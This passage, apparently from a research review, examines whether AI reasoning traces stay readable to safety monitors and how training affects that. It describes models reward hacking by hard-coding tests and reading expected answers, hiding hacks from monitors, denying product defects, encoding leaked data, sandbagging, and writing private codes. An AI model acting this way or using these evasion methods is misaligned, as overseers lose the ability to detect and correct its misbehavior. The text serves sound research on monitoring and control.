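These remedies have drawbacks. Two networks need more memory than one, and the output network has to learn to use reasoning that it didn't write. Splitting the reward also prevents some useful training. When a model's reasoning helps lead it to refuse a dangerous request, a developer might want to encourage that reasoning, but a reward that reaches only the output can't do so. It might instead produce a model that reasons toward helping and then refuses at the last moment, which would be easy to monitor but not very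 reassuring.

The separation also has to hold through later stages of development, because a developer could keep every reward away from the reasoning in the current run and still start from a model with bad reasoning habits. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate outputs from earlier ones, so a new model may inherit reasoning that monitors can't use. A reader of the review adds that imitation could teach a model that its reasoning should look nice even if the examples came from a monitorable model, though the reader isn't sure how much either effect matters in practice.

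### Ratings and repairs

Korbak and colleagues mention two less direct routes, through human ratings and through repairs to training tasks. Raters who see the reasoning may be swayed by it, but their ratings can change the reasoning only if the outputs carry some trace of it. If two answers are identical and raters prefer the one that followed politer reasoning, a reward model that sees only the answers cannot learn that preference. But suppose that answers written after suspicious reasoning tend to be curt. The reward model may learn to mark down curt answers, and because the reasoning shares credit with the answer, training will then discourage the reasoning that leads to them. The effect of ratings therefore depends on several steps that could fail, and developers can easily remove the first by not showing raters the reasoning.

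Fixing the bugs that a monitor finds is much safer than penalizing the reasoning, because a hack stops working once its bug is fixed, whether or not the model mentions the hack. But the monitor determines which bugs the developer fixes.

Suppose 100 training tasks have exploitable bugs. In 80 of them the model writes about the exploit, and in the other 20 it doesn't. A monitor catches 95% of the stated exploits and none of the unstated ones, so the developer repairs 76 tasks. The model exploits 20 of the remaining 24 bugs silently, so the silent share has risen from 20% to 83%. The next model trained on these tasks will have far fewer chances to cheat, but this monitor will miss most of its successful cheating.

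Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this effect and describe the pressure as "very slight". Their account of the frontier run suggests that it may be small partly because people find some bugs without the monitor. The researchers noticed the early-exit hack at the same time as the monitor flagged it. The monitor flagged the test-skipping hack first, but the researchers thought they would have found it soon after, because both hacks had spread to nearly every task.

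For rare exploits, however, people may depend on the monitor. In some tasks, the model decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution. In others, it read the expected values from the test files, or wrote its own version of a whole library to replace the library's checking functions. If developers learn about such exploits only from the reasoning, they will fix only those it mentions, and training will keep rewarding the rest. Inspecting random tasks or searching the code for known tricks would weaken this effect, because these methods can find exploits that the reasoning doesn't mention.

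Known bugs are still worth fixing. In the example above, the repairs removed 76 of 100 opportunities to cheat, which is a large benefit compared with an effect that nobody has yet observed.

### Writing the explanation separately

If training the output can change the reasoning before it, a developer might use some other text for the explanation. Three designs do this, each using the extra text for a different purpose, and each can mislead readers in a different way.

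The simplest approach, suggested by Baker and colleagues, is to have a second model summarize the reasoning for the user. The developer trains the summarizer to be clear and to follow the usage policies. The original reasoning stays unrestricted, and the monitor still reads it. In the chemical example, the user could read that the model considered the request and refused it as dangerous, while the monitor would see exactly what the model had considered.

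A summarizer trained to please users may learn to leave out whatever would worry them. Users would then read a reassuring summary that doesn't match the reasoning, and they would have no way to tell. To check for this, the developer could give one monitor the summary and another the original reasoning, and compare how often each detects misbehavior. If user ratings of the summaries also help train the reasoning model, they will reward reasoning that is easy to summarize attractively. The reasoning model should therefore receive no reward that depends on the summary, and the summarizer should have its own weights.

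Another design, Kim and Lee's two-stage arrangement, almost eliminated the legibility tax in their experiment. They first train a solver only for correct answers and then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's work for the verifier, so training for checkability never changes the solver. As in the original game, a sneaky version of the translator tries to get the verifier to accept wrong answers. Kim and Lee give this version the correct answer so that it can avoid it without having to solve the problem.

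They call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution. On 1,024 held-out problems, 99.8% of the translations did. This is much weaker than the faithfulness needed for monitoring, because the translator may reach the same answer by different steps. Suppose a solver recommends hiring Tim because he is a man, and the translator justifies the recommendation by his experience instead. The translation counts as faithful because the recommendation is the same, even though it omits the solver's reason.

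The translator is supposed to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. Kim and Lee note in their proof that, in the idealized game, the honest translator then has the same job as the sneaky one, which is to get the verifier to accept a wrong answer, and they rely on the verifier to reject it.

Their practical reward partly corrects for this. A translation gets −2 if it changes the solver's answer, or if the verifier rates it no more convincing than the average for its group. Otherwise, it gets its relative score when the solver is right, and minus that score when the solver is wrong. A translation with a relative score of 1.2 therefore gets 1.2 for a right answer and −1.2 for a wrong one. But an unconvincing translation of a wrong answer gets −2, which is lower than −1.2. The reward therefore discourages the translator from making a very convincing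 case for a wrong answer, but doesn't train it to make the mistake easy to see.

The choice of verifier also matters. In a preliminary experiment with a verifier a third of the size, Kim and Lee saw only limited improvement in how legible the translations looked. A good translator could still be very useful for mathematics, where a proof can be checked on its own. But a monitor meant to find out why the solver chose an answer should read the solver's own working.

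*A Concrete Roadmap* considers a translator, a separate system that might convert a model's reasoning back into text a monitor can follow if that reasoning became unreadable. The translator would need training to preserve the model's reasons as well as its answer, and it is hard to check whether it has done so when the original is unreadable.

In the third design, the model reports its own misconduct. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method of training models to write such reports, which it calls confessions. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, researchers trained GPT-5 on various tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning, but a quarter of the time they trained it on a report instead. In those cases, the model performed the task, then reported whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy and confessed any violations.

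The report is rewarded separately from the task. If confessing reduced the task reward, the model would soon learn not to confess. With separate rewards, a model that edits the tests keeps whatever reward the edited tests earn it and can earn more by admitting what it did. This doesn't require the answer to look honest or the reasoning to take any particular form. It also gives users and developers a direct statement about misconduct, which is easier to act on than a long trace.

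However, a grader has to judge whether the confession is true. Suppose the model breaks the policy in 20 of 100 tasks and the grader can recognize only 15 of those violations. A model that confesses to all 20 may lose reward for the five the grader missed, while one that confesses to only those 15 gets full reward. Training then rewards the model for predicting which violations the grader will recognize. The method depends on truthful confession being easier to learn than reliably predicting the grader, which seems plausible when violations are obvious but less so when they are subtle.

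The same network writes the reasoning, the answer and the confession, so training one could change the others. Learning to admit violations in the confession might make the model more candid in its reasoning. But if the update also rewards the reasoning that came before the confession, and the grader can be fooled, training will reinforce innocent-looking reasoning along with the denial that follows it. Limiting the update to the confession's own tokens would prevent this direct reinforcement, but the reasoning could still change through the shared weights.

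A confession can also cover only what the model is able to report. In the cases where a hint changed an answer and neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it, even an honest model may be unable to report the hint's influence. And developers will be tempted to penalize the behavior that confessions reveal. If they reduce the task reward whenever the model confesses, the two rewards are no longer separate, and the model can again gain reward by falsely denying what it did.

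## Does reasoning stay readable when nobody trains it?

Outcome-based training changes the chain of thought but gives no extra reward for making it readable. The advice to leave reasoning unoptimized therefore assumes that the habits models picked up from human text will last through long training that does nothing to maintain them.

### What the reward doesn't hold in place

Suppose a model has to find the total price of 12 tickets at $35 and 3 tickets at $20. It might write "Twelve tickets cost $420 and the other three cost $60, so the total is $480." It might also write "12×35=420; +60; 480", mix English and Chinese, or write only the answer. If all of these lead to $480 equally often, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the full sentence.

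The reward can even favor less readable reasoning. DeepSeek-AI limited R1-Zero's responses to 32,768 tokens for most of its training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy and length both jumped when the company doubled the limit, so the limit had probably been preventing some correct answers. Under such a limit, terse notes leave room for more work. A bilingual model can also use whichever language's word comes more readily, and once a model can do a step reliably in its activations, writing the step down earns no extra reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that reasoning could drift simply because training updates are noisy.

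Habits learned from human text counteract these pressures because the model has to use its own notes, and it learned how words work from human writing. A private abbreviation helps only once the model writes and interprets it consistently, whereas "420" and "therefore" work from the start. A model trained on human text also rarely writes in a private code, so training has little of it to reinforce. During R1-Zero's training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Its style changed a great deal, but it still used ordinary English words.

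Developers can slow the drift by penalizing a model for moving away from a reference model. DeepSeek-AI used a small penalty of this kind when training R1-Zero, but replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore did more to limit how quickly the model changed than how far it moved over 10,400 steps.

### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

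By the time DeepSeek-AI released R1 in January 2025, it had already seen one form of drift in R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese. The company had left R1-Zero's reasoning ungraded because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones. For R1, it first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then added a reward for language consistency:

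*R* = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

If the target language is English and 900 of 1,000 words are English, *R* is 0.9. DeepSeek-AI added *R* directly to the other rewards, so training optimized the chain of thought itself for legibility.

The pressure can be stronger than the formula suggests, because training compares each response with its group. Suppose all 16 responses to a problem are correct, but half are 98% English and half are 96% English. The rewards for correctness are equal, so *A* depends only on language. It is +1 for the more English half and −1 for the rest. If half of the answers are wrong, the same two percentage points change *A* by only about 0.04. The language reward therefore matters most on problems the model already solves reliably.

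DeepSeek-AI tested a reward for language consistency on a 7-billion-parameter model that mixed languages in its reasoning. Consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. The company accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer reasoning they can read.

In this experiment DeepSeek-AI compared language and performance but did not compare how much misbehavior a monitor could catch. There is little reason to assume that a monitor would catch more. A monitor that reads both languages loses little when a model switches between them. The formula also gives the maximum score to any English text, including a single word or a chain of thought that leaves out a plan to cheat.

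### How readable later models are

In October 2025, Emmons and colleagues rated five reasoning models on their 0–4 scales for legibility and coverage. A legibility score of 2 means some parts make no sense, and a chain of thought that is only filler scores 0 for coverage.

They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and checked it by damaging good chains of thought in known ways. When they encoded the text or swapped its words for nonsense, legibility fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. When they deleted paragraphs, coverage fell but legibility often stayed high. They then graded reasoning from difficult benchmarks in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles, keeping only correct answers because a model that fails a hard problem may simply have been confused.

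| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No chain of thought scored below 2 for legibility, and the grader criticized the weakest ones for being circular or convoluted, not for using a code. R1 still switched to Chinese occasionally, even though DeepSeek-AI had trained it to keep to one language. Because of that training, R1's high score is poor evidence that reasoning stays readable without it.

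These results count against the fear that models had already developed a private language by late 2025, at least on benchmark questions they could answer. Emmons and colleagues warn that the ratings may be too favorable for other tasks. Schoen and colleagues had already found a strange writing style in other chains of thought in 2025, and Emmons and colleagues imitated that style as one of their ways of damaging text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows a milder shorthand in a sample of GPT-5.5's reasoning, which begins "We need answer multiple choice." Some words are missing, but a reader can still follow it.

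High ratings also don't establish that the reasoning is informative. Emmons and colleagues say that a legible chain of thought may reveal nothing about the output. Coverage comes closer to what a monitor needs, but a gap in coverage can be harmless. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can do that step itself can still follow the working. Conversely, a chain of thought may fully justify an answer but omit what swayed the model, as in the earlier hiring example. To detect such an omission, researchers have to know what influenced the answer and test whether a monitor can identify it.

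### A score based on what monitors catch

OpenAI published a set of such tests in December 2025, with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. They fall into three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell that this changed the model's answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, for example because they require a certain theorem, and ask which steps the model took.
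- Outcome-property tests ask about a fact that researchers can check in the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score for each is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the monitor's recall, and TNR, the true-negative rate, is the share of innocent cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that gets both right 90% of the time scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores 0, because its TNR is 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. A monitor therefore can't score well just by being suspicious, or by never flagging anything when cheating is rare.

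The score is a product, so it doesn't show which kind of mistake the monitor made, since 0.9 × 0.5 equals 0.5 × 0.9. It also depends on the threshold of suspicion at which the monitor flags a case. *OwlSight* (2026) trained small models as monitors and used the same score, but fixed one threshold for each monitor across all 11 test categories, so that the researchers couldn't pick the threshold that gave the best score in each category.

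In an intervention test, researchers also have to establish that the hint affected the model's answers. They sample the model's answer to each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. Even if the hint has no effect, the hinted answer will by chance be more common with the hint on about half of the problems. OpenAI's original method kept all of those problems and counted the monitor as having missed an influence that didn't exist.

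In one of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs, the score for how revealing the model's reasoning was on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, appeared to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues traced this false alarm to problems on which the model wasn't really sandbagging. Their revised method uses 60% of the samples to select problems with a clear effect, and calculates the score from the other 40%. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, too few to report a score. A falling score can therefore result from better behavior, so one has to check the underlying cases before concluding that the reasoning has become less revealing.

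### Longer reasoning, more training and larger models

OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and outputs. But scores were very low on Scruples, a test in which a user suggests an answer to a moral question and the monitor has to tell whether the suggestion swayed the model.

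Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, presumably because it gave the monitor more evidence. Padding might not help, because the models wrote this extra text while working on the task, which made it more likely to contain the considerations that mattered.

The most direct evidence on drift comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its frontier training runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracks the same measure while two models train on problems with checkable answers, and describes the improvement as spontaneous. These findings seem to conflict with the earlier experiment in which rewarding only correct answers made mathematics solutions unintelligible. But that experiment used models without separate reasoning and tested hurried people, who may give up on a messy text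 that a language model can still search for a hint. OpenAI also studied only two runs, and it says that much larger ones might turn out differently.

Model size seems more worrying, because a larger network does more computation for each token and so may need less written reasoning. OpenAI trained a family of models with pretraining compute spanning a factor of 100, then trained each on the same reinforcement learning tasks. At equal capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A developer could therefore deploy the smaller model and pay for the extra tokens, a form of monitorability tax. The trend is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and a medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern. The capability tests also covered only mathematics, science and coding.

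### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's tests earlier in 2026 found that GPT-5.6 Sol was about as easy to monitor on average as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

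Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing before acting. In three environments, including one about covert sabotage and one with impossible coding tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length.

The length of the reasoning explains only part of the difference. When both models wrote little about the impossible coding tasks, Astra was still harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of its choice of words. Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate obfuscation, but a monitor may miss the hack whether or not the wording is deliberate.

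Two other environments showed a gap even at longer lengths. One tests whether a coding agent destroys a user's protected work. In the other, patients ask health questions and add their own opinion about the diagnosis. That opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning presented the conclusion as if it had come from the medical evidence alone. A monitor could find this reasoning clear and still miss the opinion's influence, which is the most important thing for it to detect.

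Scores on the health test seem to have risen and then fallen, rather than declined steadily. GPT-5.5 also tended to present its diagnosis as independent of the patient's suggestion. GPT-5.6 Sol more often connected the two, which raised its score, and then Astra did so less. The monitor changed from GPT-5 Thinking in one system card to GPT-5.6 Sol in the next, so scores can't be compared directly between the cards, but each card compares two models under the same monitor. Monitorability on a given task can apparently rise or fall from one model to the next without the developer intending it.

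Astra's actions and final answers were easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. On the health test, its answers to users acknowledged the patient's opinion more often. The improvement was less reassuring in the sabotage environment, where Astra leaked confidential figures in conspicuous encoded comments while GPT-5.6 Sol hid them more skillfully. But even a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol across most output lengths.

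Astra can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which suggest that the length of tasks a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Korbak and colleagues had expected monitoring to work best on tasks where a model needs to write out its reasoning, and there are considerably fewer of those for Astra.

OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the chain of thought. If so, a developer largely followed the advice to leave reasoning alone, and the reasoning became less useful to monitors anyway. A new generation of models differs in many ways, so outcome-based reward isn't necessarily the cause. The trade outlet Forkast blames a technique called recurrent depth, in which a network reuses its layers to compute more before writing each token. OpenAI is quite confident that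 architecture doesn't explain a related change, Astra's greater control over what it writes in its reasoning. Architecture could still have contributed to shorter reasoning, but Forkast's report is weak evidence that it did.

If future generations of models show similar declines, OpenAI expects to soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehavior. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, says such monitoring will very likely no longer be adequate in a year.

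### What training for legibility could fix

Astra makes it hard to argue that developers can preserve monitorability just by keeping rewards off the reasoning. They may need to actively maintain it, which supports part of the case for training. Astra supports training for legibility much less, because its reasoning was mostly too short or left out the relevant influence. A reward for clear English would not address either problem and might make both harder to notice, since readers tend to trust a clear explanation.

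Legibility training makes more sense when reasoning mixes languages or uses a shorthand that monitors can't follow. Unlike a penalty on suspicious reasoning, the language-consistency reward doesn't penalize a model for admitting to cheating, as long as the admission is in the right language, so the model has no direct incentive to hide the cheating. The reward could still have side effects. For example, a model might learn to write less when it can't use its preferred notation. Developers who use such a reward should measure g-mean² with and without it, as DeepSeek-AI did for language and performance.

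The developer may also be able to get more information without training the reasoning. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they finished a task, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", with the original reasoning still in view. This generally made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned only briefly at first. Monitoring improved less when the monitor saw only the follow-up answer and not the new reasoning before it, so the models still revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies. These results are preliminary and come from models up to GPT-5 Thinking, which wrote down more of their reasoning than Astra does.

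## Can reasoning be trained to tell a monitor more?

Reasoning can become less useful to monitors even if no reward encourages this, so a developer might want a reward that counteracts it. In October 2026, Anwar and colleagues proposed one. They think developers should train explicitly for monitorability, as they already train for good behavior, but should keep monitors' verdicts out of the reward. This third position in the debate puts direct optimization pressure on the chain of thought, which people who want to leave it alone advise against. But it doesn't reward reasoning for being valid, as process supervision would, or for looking innocent, as a penalty would.

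A more obvious method is to let a monitor read the reasoning and reward the model when the monitor correctly predicts its behavior. *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott et al., 2025) studied this method. Anwar and colleagues describe the gains as limited and inconsistent, and suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives a model little guidance on how to change its reasoning. The method also needs examples for which the developer already knows the truth. Training on labelled cases of test tampering may produce reasoning that reveals test tampering, but reading a chain of thought is appealing partly because it can expose misconduct nobody thought to label.

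### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues instead reward reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. They try to increase *I*(*o*; *z* | *x*), the conditional mutual information introduced earlier, with the whole output *o* in place of a single property *v*. Whether a program cheats and whether a reply is false both depend on the output, so reasoning that gives more information about the output may help with monitoring tasks that nobody specified during training.

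The model writes *n* responses to the same prompt, and the reward for response *i* is

*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × [log π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log((1/*n*) Σₖ π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))]

Here π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ) is the probability that the model writes output *i* after reasoning *k*, and |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. The first term in the brackets uses the output's own reasoning, and the second averages over all *n* chains of thought. The reward is high if an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the others.

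Suppose *n* is 2 and the output is the single token "yes". If the model would write "yes" with probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other reasoning, the average is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is 0, however long and clear the reasoning is. If they are swapped, the reward is ln(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92.

In the earlier coding example, a chain of thought that contains "I will just hard-code the two cases" gets a high reward because it makes the hard-coded program much more likely than the other chains of thought do. Bland reasoning that could just as well have led to the real function gets a lower reward, and neither reward requires a monitor to judge the reasoning.

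The average reward could rise because informative reasoning became more informative, which wouldn't help a monitor with the cases it misses. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile. Extra information doesn't increase the reward above that level, so training concentrates on the less informative chains of thought. In every matched comparison, this version got higher monitorability ratings than one that used the plain average, both overall and for the worst response to each question.

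### Making a private code costly

The reward depends only on whether the reasoning predicts the output, not on what the words ordinarily mean. A model could write "I'll solve this properly" before every hack and "I'll hard-code it" before every honest program. This reasoning would predict the output perfectly and receive full reward, but it would mislead anyone who read it as English.

To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalize the model for changing how likely each output is after a given chain of thought. The original model usually writes a real function after "I'll solve this properly", so a model that writes a hack there differs greatly from the original. They measure the difference with the χ² divergence, which is the squared change in each output's probability divided by its original probability, summed over all outputs.

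Suppose that after a chain of thought, the original model writes the real function 90% of the time and a hack 10% of the time. A shift to 80% and 20% gives a divergence of 0.1²/0.9 + 0.1²/0.1, or about 0.11. A shift to 50% and 50% gives about 1.78. The researchers set a limit on this divergence, usually between 0.4 and 1, and the penalty's weight increases whenever training exceeds it.

Limiting changes in the model's overall mix of outputs would not prevent a private code, because the two sentences could swap meanings while the number of hacks stayed the same. The penalty the researchers chose holds the meaning of each chain of thought roughly fixed but lets the model write different ones, so its overall behavior can still change a lot.

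### Recovering what a length penalty removed

A developer can save money by rewarding short reasoning, but the model can then leave out steps that a monitor needs. To measure this effect, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a length penalty that applied only when every response in a group was correct. After 200 steps, its median reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 881 to 261 tokens. A language model rated each chain of thought for legibility and coverage, and the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition fell from 78% to 59%.

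The researchers then trained the shortened model with their own objective. On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. It recovered 24% and kept 73% of the savings on AIME, and recovered 42% and kept 82% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. Neither AIME nor MMLU-Pro closely resembled the training questions, so some of the benefit carried over to other subjects.

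However, the reasoning had also become longer again. The paper's figures allow a comparison with a model trained with the length penalty for only 100 steps.

| Test | Length penalty for 100 steps | Length penalty for 200 steps, then recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.62 with 367 tokens | 3.66 with 384 tokens |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.91 with 115 tokens | 3.91 with 119 tokens |
| AIME | 3.73 with 1,583 tokens | 3.69 with 1,637 tokens |

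A developer could have got nearly the same average scores by stopping the length penalty sooner. The recovered model did better on some measures. Its worst responses on GPQA-Diamond scored 3.44 instead of 3.34, and its accuracy on AIME was 64% instead of 61%. But most of the information recovered in this test seems to have come with the return to longer reasoning. The method may still be useful to someone who has only the shortened model.

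The length penalty had another possible drawback. After a correction for length, the model trained with the penalty obeyed instructions about how to write its reasoning 6.1% of the time, up from 3.2% for the original model. A model with more control over its reasoning might evade a monitor more easily. The recovery training did not reverse the increase, and the rate stayed between 6% and 7%.

### Models that had learned to hide

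The next test started with a model that had learned to evade a monitor. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for passing the visible tests on basic Python problems and for writing reasoning that a monitor accepted. They ran this training three times and kept the model that hacked most. They then trained it with the new objective, with no reward for passing tests or satisfying a monitor.

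| Model | Hacks | Correct programs | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New reward, without the χ² penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| New reward, with the χ² penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the penalty, the model hacked least and the monitor caught the largest share of its hacks. But about 69% of its programs were neither hacks nor correct solutions, and the monitor wrongly flagged a fifth of the programs that weren't hacks. Training with the penalty produced a much more useful model, but the monitor missed more than 60% of its remaining hacks.

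The third test used the customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and to leave its reasons for doing so out of its chain of thought. Training with the reward and the penalty cut denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect and raised the monitor's recall on the remaining denials from 39.5% to 93.1%. The model admitted the defect in 74.6% of cases, up from 17.3%.

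In this test, training without the penalty worked better and eliminated denials. That makes sense because the penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, which here was the deceptive version, so it can preserve bad habits as well as useful skills. The results also varied between runs, and the average denial rate fell to 14% at step 500 but rose again by step 700. The researchers couldn't create the same deceptive model from Qwen3-32B or Llama-70B, so this evidence comes from a single model.

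### Revealing a strategy or replacing it

A monitor can perform better because the model still cheats but now discloses it in its reasoning, or because the model stops cheating. Anwar and colleagues call the first case "revelation" and the second "replacement". Their objective rewards both, and both occurred in their experiments.

In the coding test, about 85% of the original model's programs were hacks that the monitor missed. Less frequent hacking alone, with no change in recall, would have reduced this to about 26%. Higher recall reduced it further, to about 17%, so most of the gain came from replacement. In the customer-support test, the monitor missed denials in about 34% of the cases with a defect before training and about 2% after. Fewer denials alone would have left about 15%, so revelation mattered much more there. A change in which products the model lied about can't explain the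 higher recall, because recall rose from 38.6% to 92.6% even in scenarios that produced denials both before and after training.

To find out how replacement happened in the coding test, the researchers had each version of the model write code from the other's reasoning. The hacking model solved 12.0% of problems after its own reasoning and 47.6% after the recovered model's. The recovered model solved 48.2% after its own reasoning and 10.8% after the hacking model's. So the hacking model could already turn good reasoning into correct code, and recovery training mainly made it write such reasoning again.

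Anwar and colleagues offer a hypothesis about why the model didn't start to hack openly instead. The earlier training had penalized reasoning that described a hack, so the model rarely wrote such reasoning, but it still sometimes reasoned honestly and wrote correct code. The new objective could strengthen this pattern more easily than it could produce open hacks. If so, honest solutions can replace hidden hacks only if the model can do the task honestly. A model that can't might learn to hack openly, or might not improve at all. Developers shouldn't count on the objective to fix bad behavior, and a lower hacking rate in these tests doesn't mean the objective favors honesty.

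### Effects on ordinary models

The remaining tests began with models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench. They then cut off its reasoning after each sentence, let the model continue from there, and asked monitors to predict whether the response would be safe.

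| Requests | Unsafe responses, before and after | Monitor's balanced accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 63.8% → 74.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 64.5% → 69.8% |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to safe and unsafe responses, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the stronger of two monitors, but the weaker one also improved on all three sets, as did a probe that read the model's activations. SORRY-Bench is the most interesting case because the monitor improved without any fall in unsafe responses. These gains are useful but modest, since a monitor still made many mistakes after training about what the model would do next.

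Using a test from *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, the researchers also measured how often a passage of reasoning changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points on moral questions with a cue that favored one answer. The share of chains of thought with at least one such passage rose from 24% to 32%, though the uncertainty was large and the true change could have been close to zero. The average chain of thought also grew from 35 to 78 sentences, and the share of passages that had this effect fell. The researchers chose this version after they saw that further training raised the average length to 135 sentences at step 100.

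Longer reasoning costs more money and takes a human longer to read. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because longer reasoning was already easier to monitor in OpenAI's tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the new objective raised the original GPT-OSS-120B's score only from 3.79 to 3.84, but increased its median length from 881 to 1,269 tokens. A fairer test would compare the trained model with one allowed to reason for longer without the new objective.

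### The same signal during ordinary training

In February 2026, Anwar and colleagues had used the same measure for prevention. They added it to the rewards for the task and for satisfying a monitor, instead of applying it afterwards in a separate stage. Their total reward was

*r* = task reward + monitor reward + min(*a* × *Î*, *b*)

where *Î* is the estimate of how much the reasoning says about the output, *a* sets how strongly changes in it count, and *b* caps what the model can earn from it.

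They tested this on three tasks with flawed grading. The first was the set of Python problems with two visible tests. The second was a set of hard mathematics problems whose grader accepted any negative number as correct. In the third, the model had to translate a theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but the grader checked only that the result was valid Lean, so a model could pass by submitting a trivial statement.

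On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the model was rewarded only for the task. The model wrote sensible reasoning and then used the exploit anyway. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made this worse. With the third term in the reward, the model gradually stopped hacking on the Python problems and never started on the mathematics problems. It still hacked on the Lean task, though much less.

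With only the task reward, the Lean reasoning scored a perfect 4.0 for legibility but less than 1 for coverage. The added term raised coverage to 2.5 and left legibility almost unchanged. A developer who had checked only whether people could follow the reasoning would have missed the low coverage.

Anwar and colleagues also tried a reward of +1 when the monitor's verdict matched the truth and −1 when it didn't. This worked well too, so the weak results from rewarding accuracy directly may not hold in every setting. But this reward requires a correct label for every response, while their own measure did nearly as well on the Python and mathematics tasks without any labels.

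But too much of the new reward can do harm. In a smaller model, a high cap led to very simple reasoning followed by programs that didn't even work as hacks. A low cap didn't reliably prevent hacking. The researchers had to tune *a* and *b* for each setting, using hidden tests that a developer may not have. The separate stage proposed in October has fewer competing rewards, but someone still has to choose the budget for the penalty.

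### When informative reasoning is no help

A model might learn to raise this reward without telling a monitor anything useful, most simply by copying the answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B how the reward worked and trained it for 500 steps. With one version of the explanation, the share of chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. The model once wrote, "That yields high MI." But a grader found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of responses, and the reward rose only a little. Copying the answer does not raise the reward if the other chains of thought make the same answer just as likely.

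A private code is harder to rule out. To encourage one, the researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter model equations such as 32*u* + 4 = 3044. They rewarded it for finding the right answer while its reasoning convinced a monitor that it would get the wrong one. At first the model simply left out steps. When the researchers added the reward for informative reasoning, five runs turned out in three ways:

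- In one run, the model gave up on fooling the monitor and wrote out nearly every step.
- In three runs, it wrote out more steps but also included mistakes, which it ignored when it gave its answer.
- In one run, in which the researchers had told the monitor to accept incomplete reasoning, it wrote text that the monitor couldn't follow, and its accuracy collapsed.

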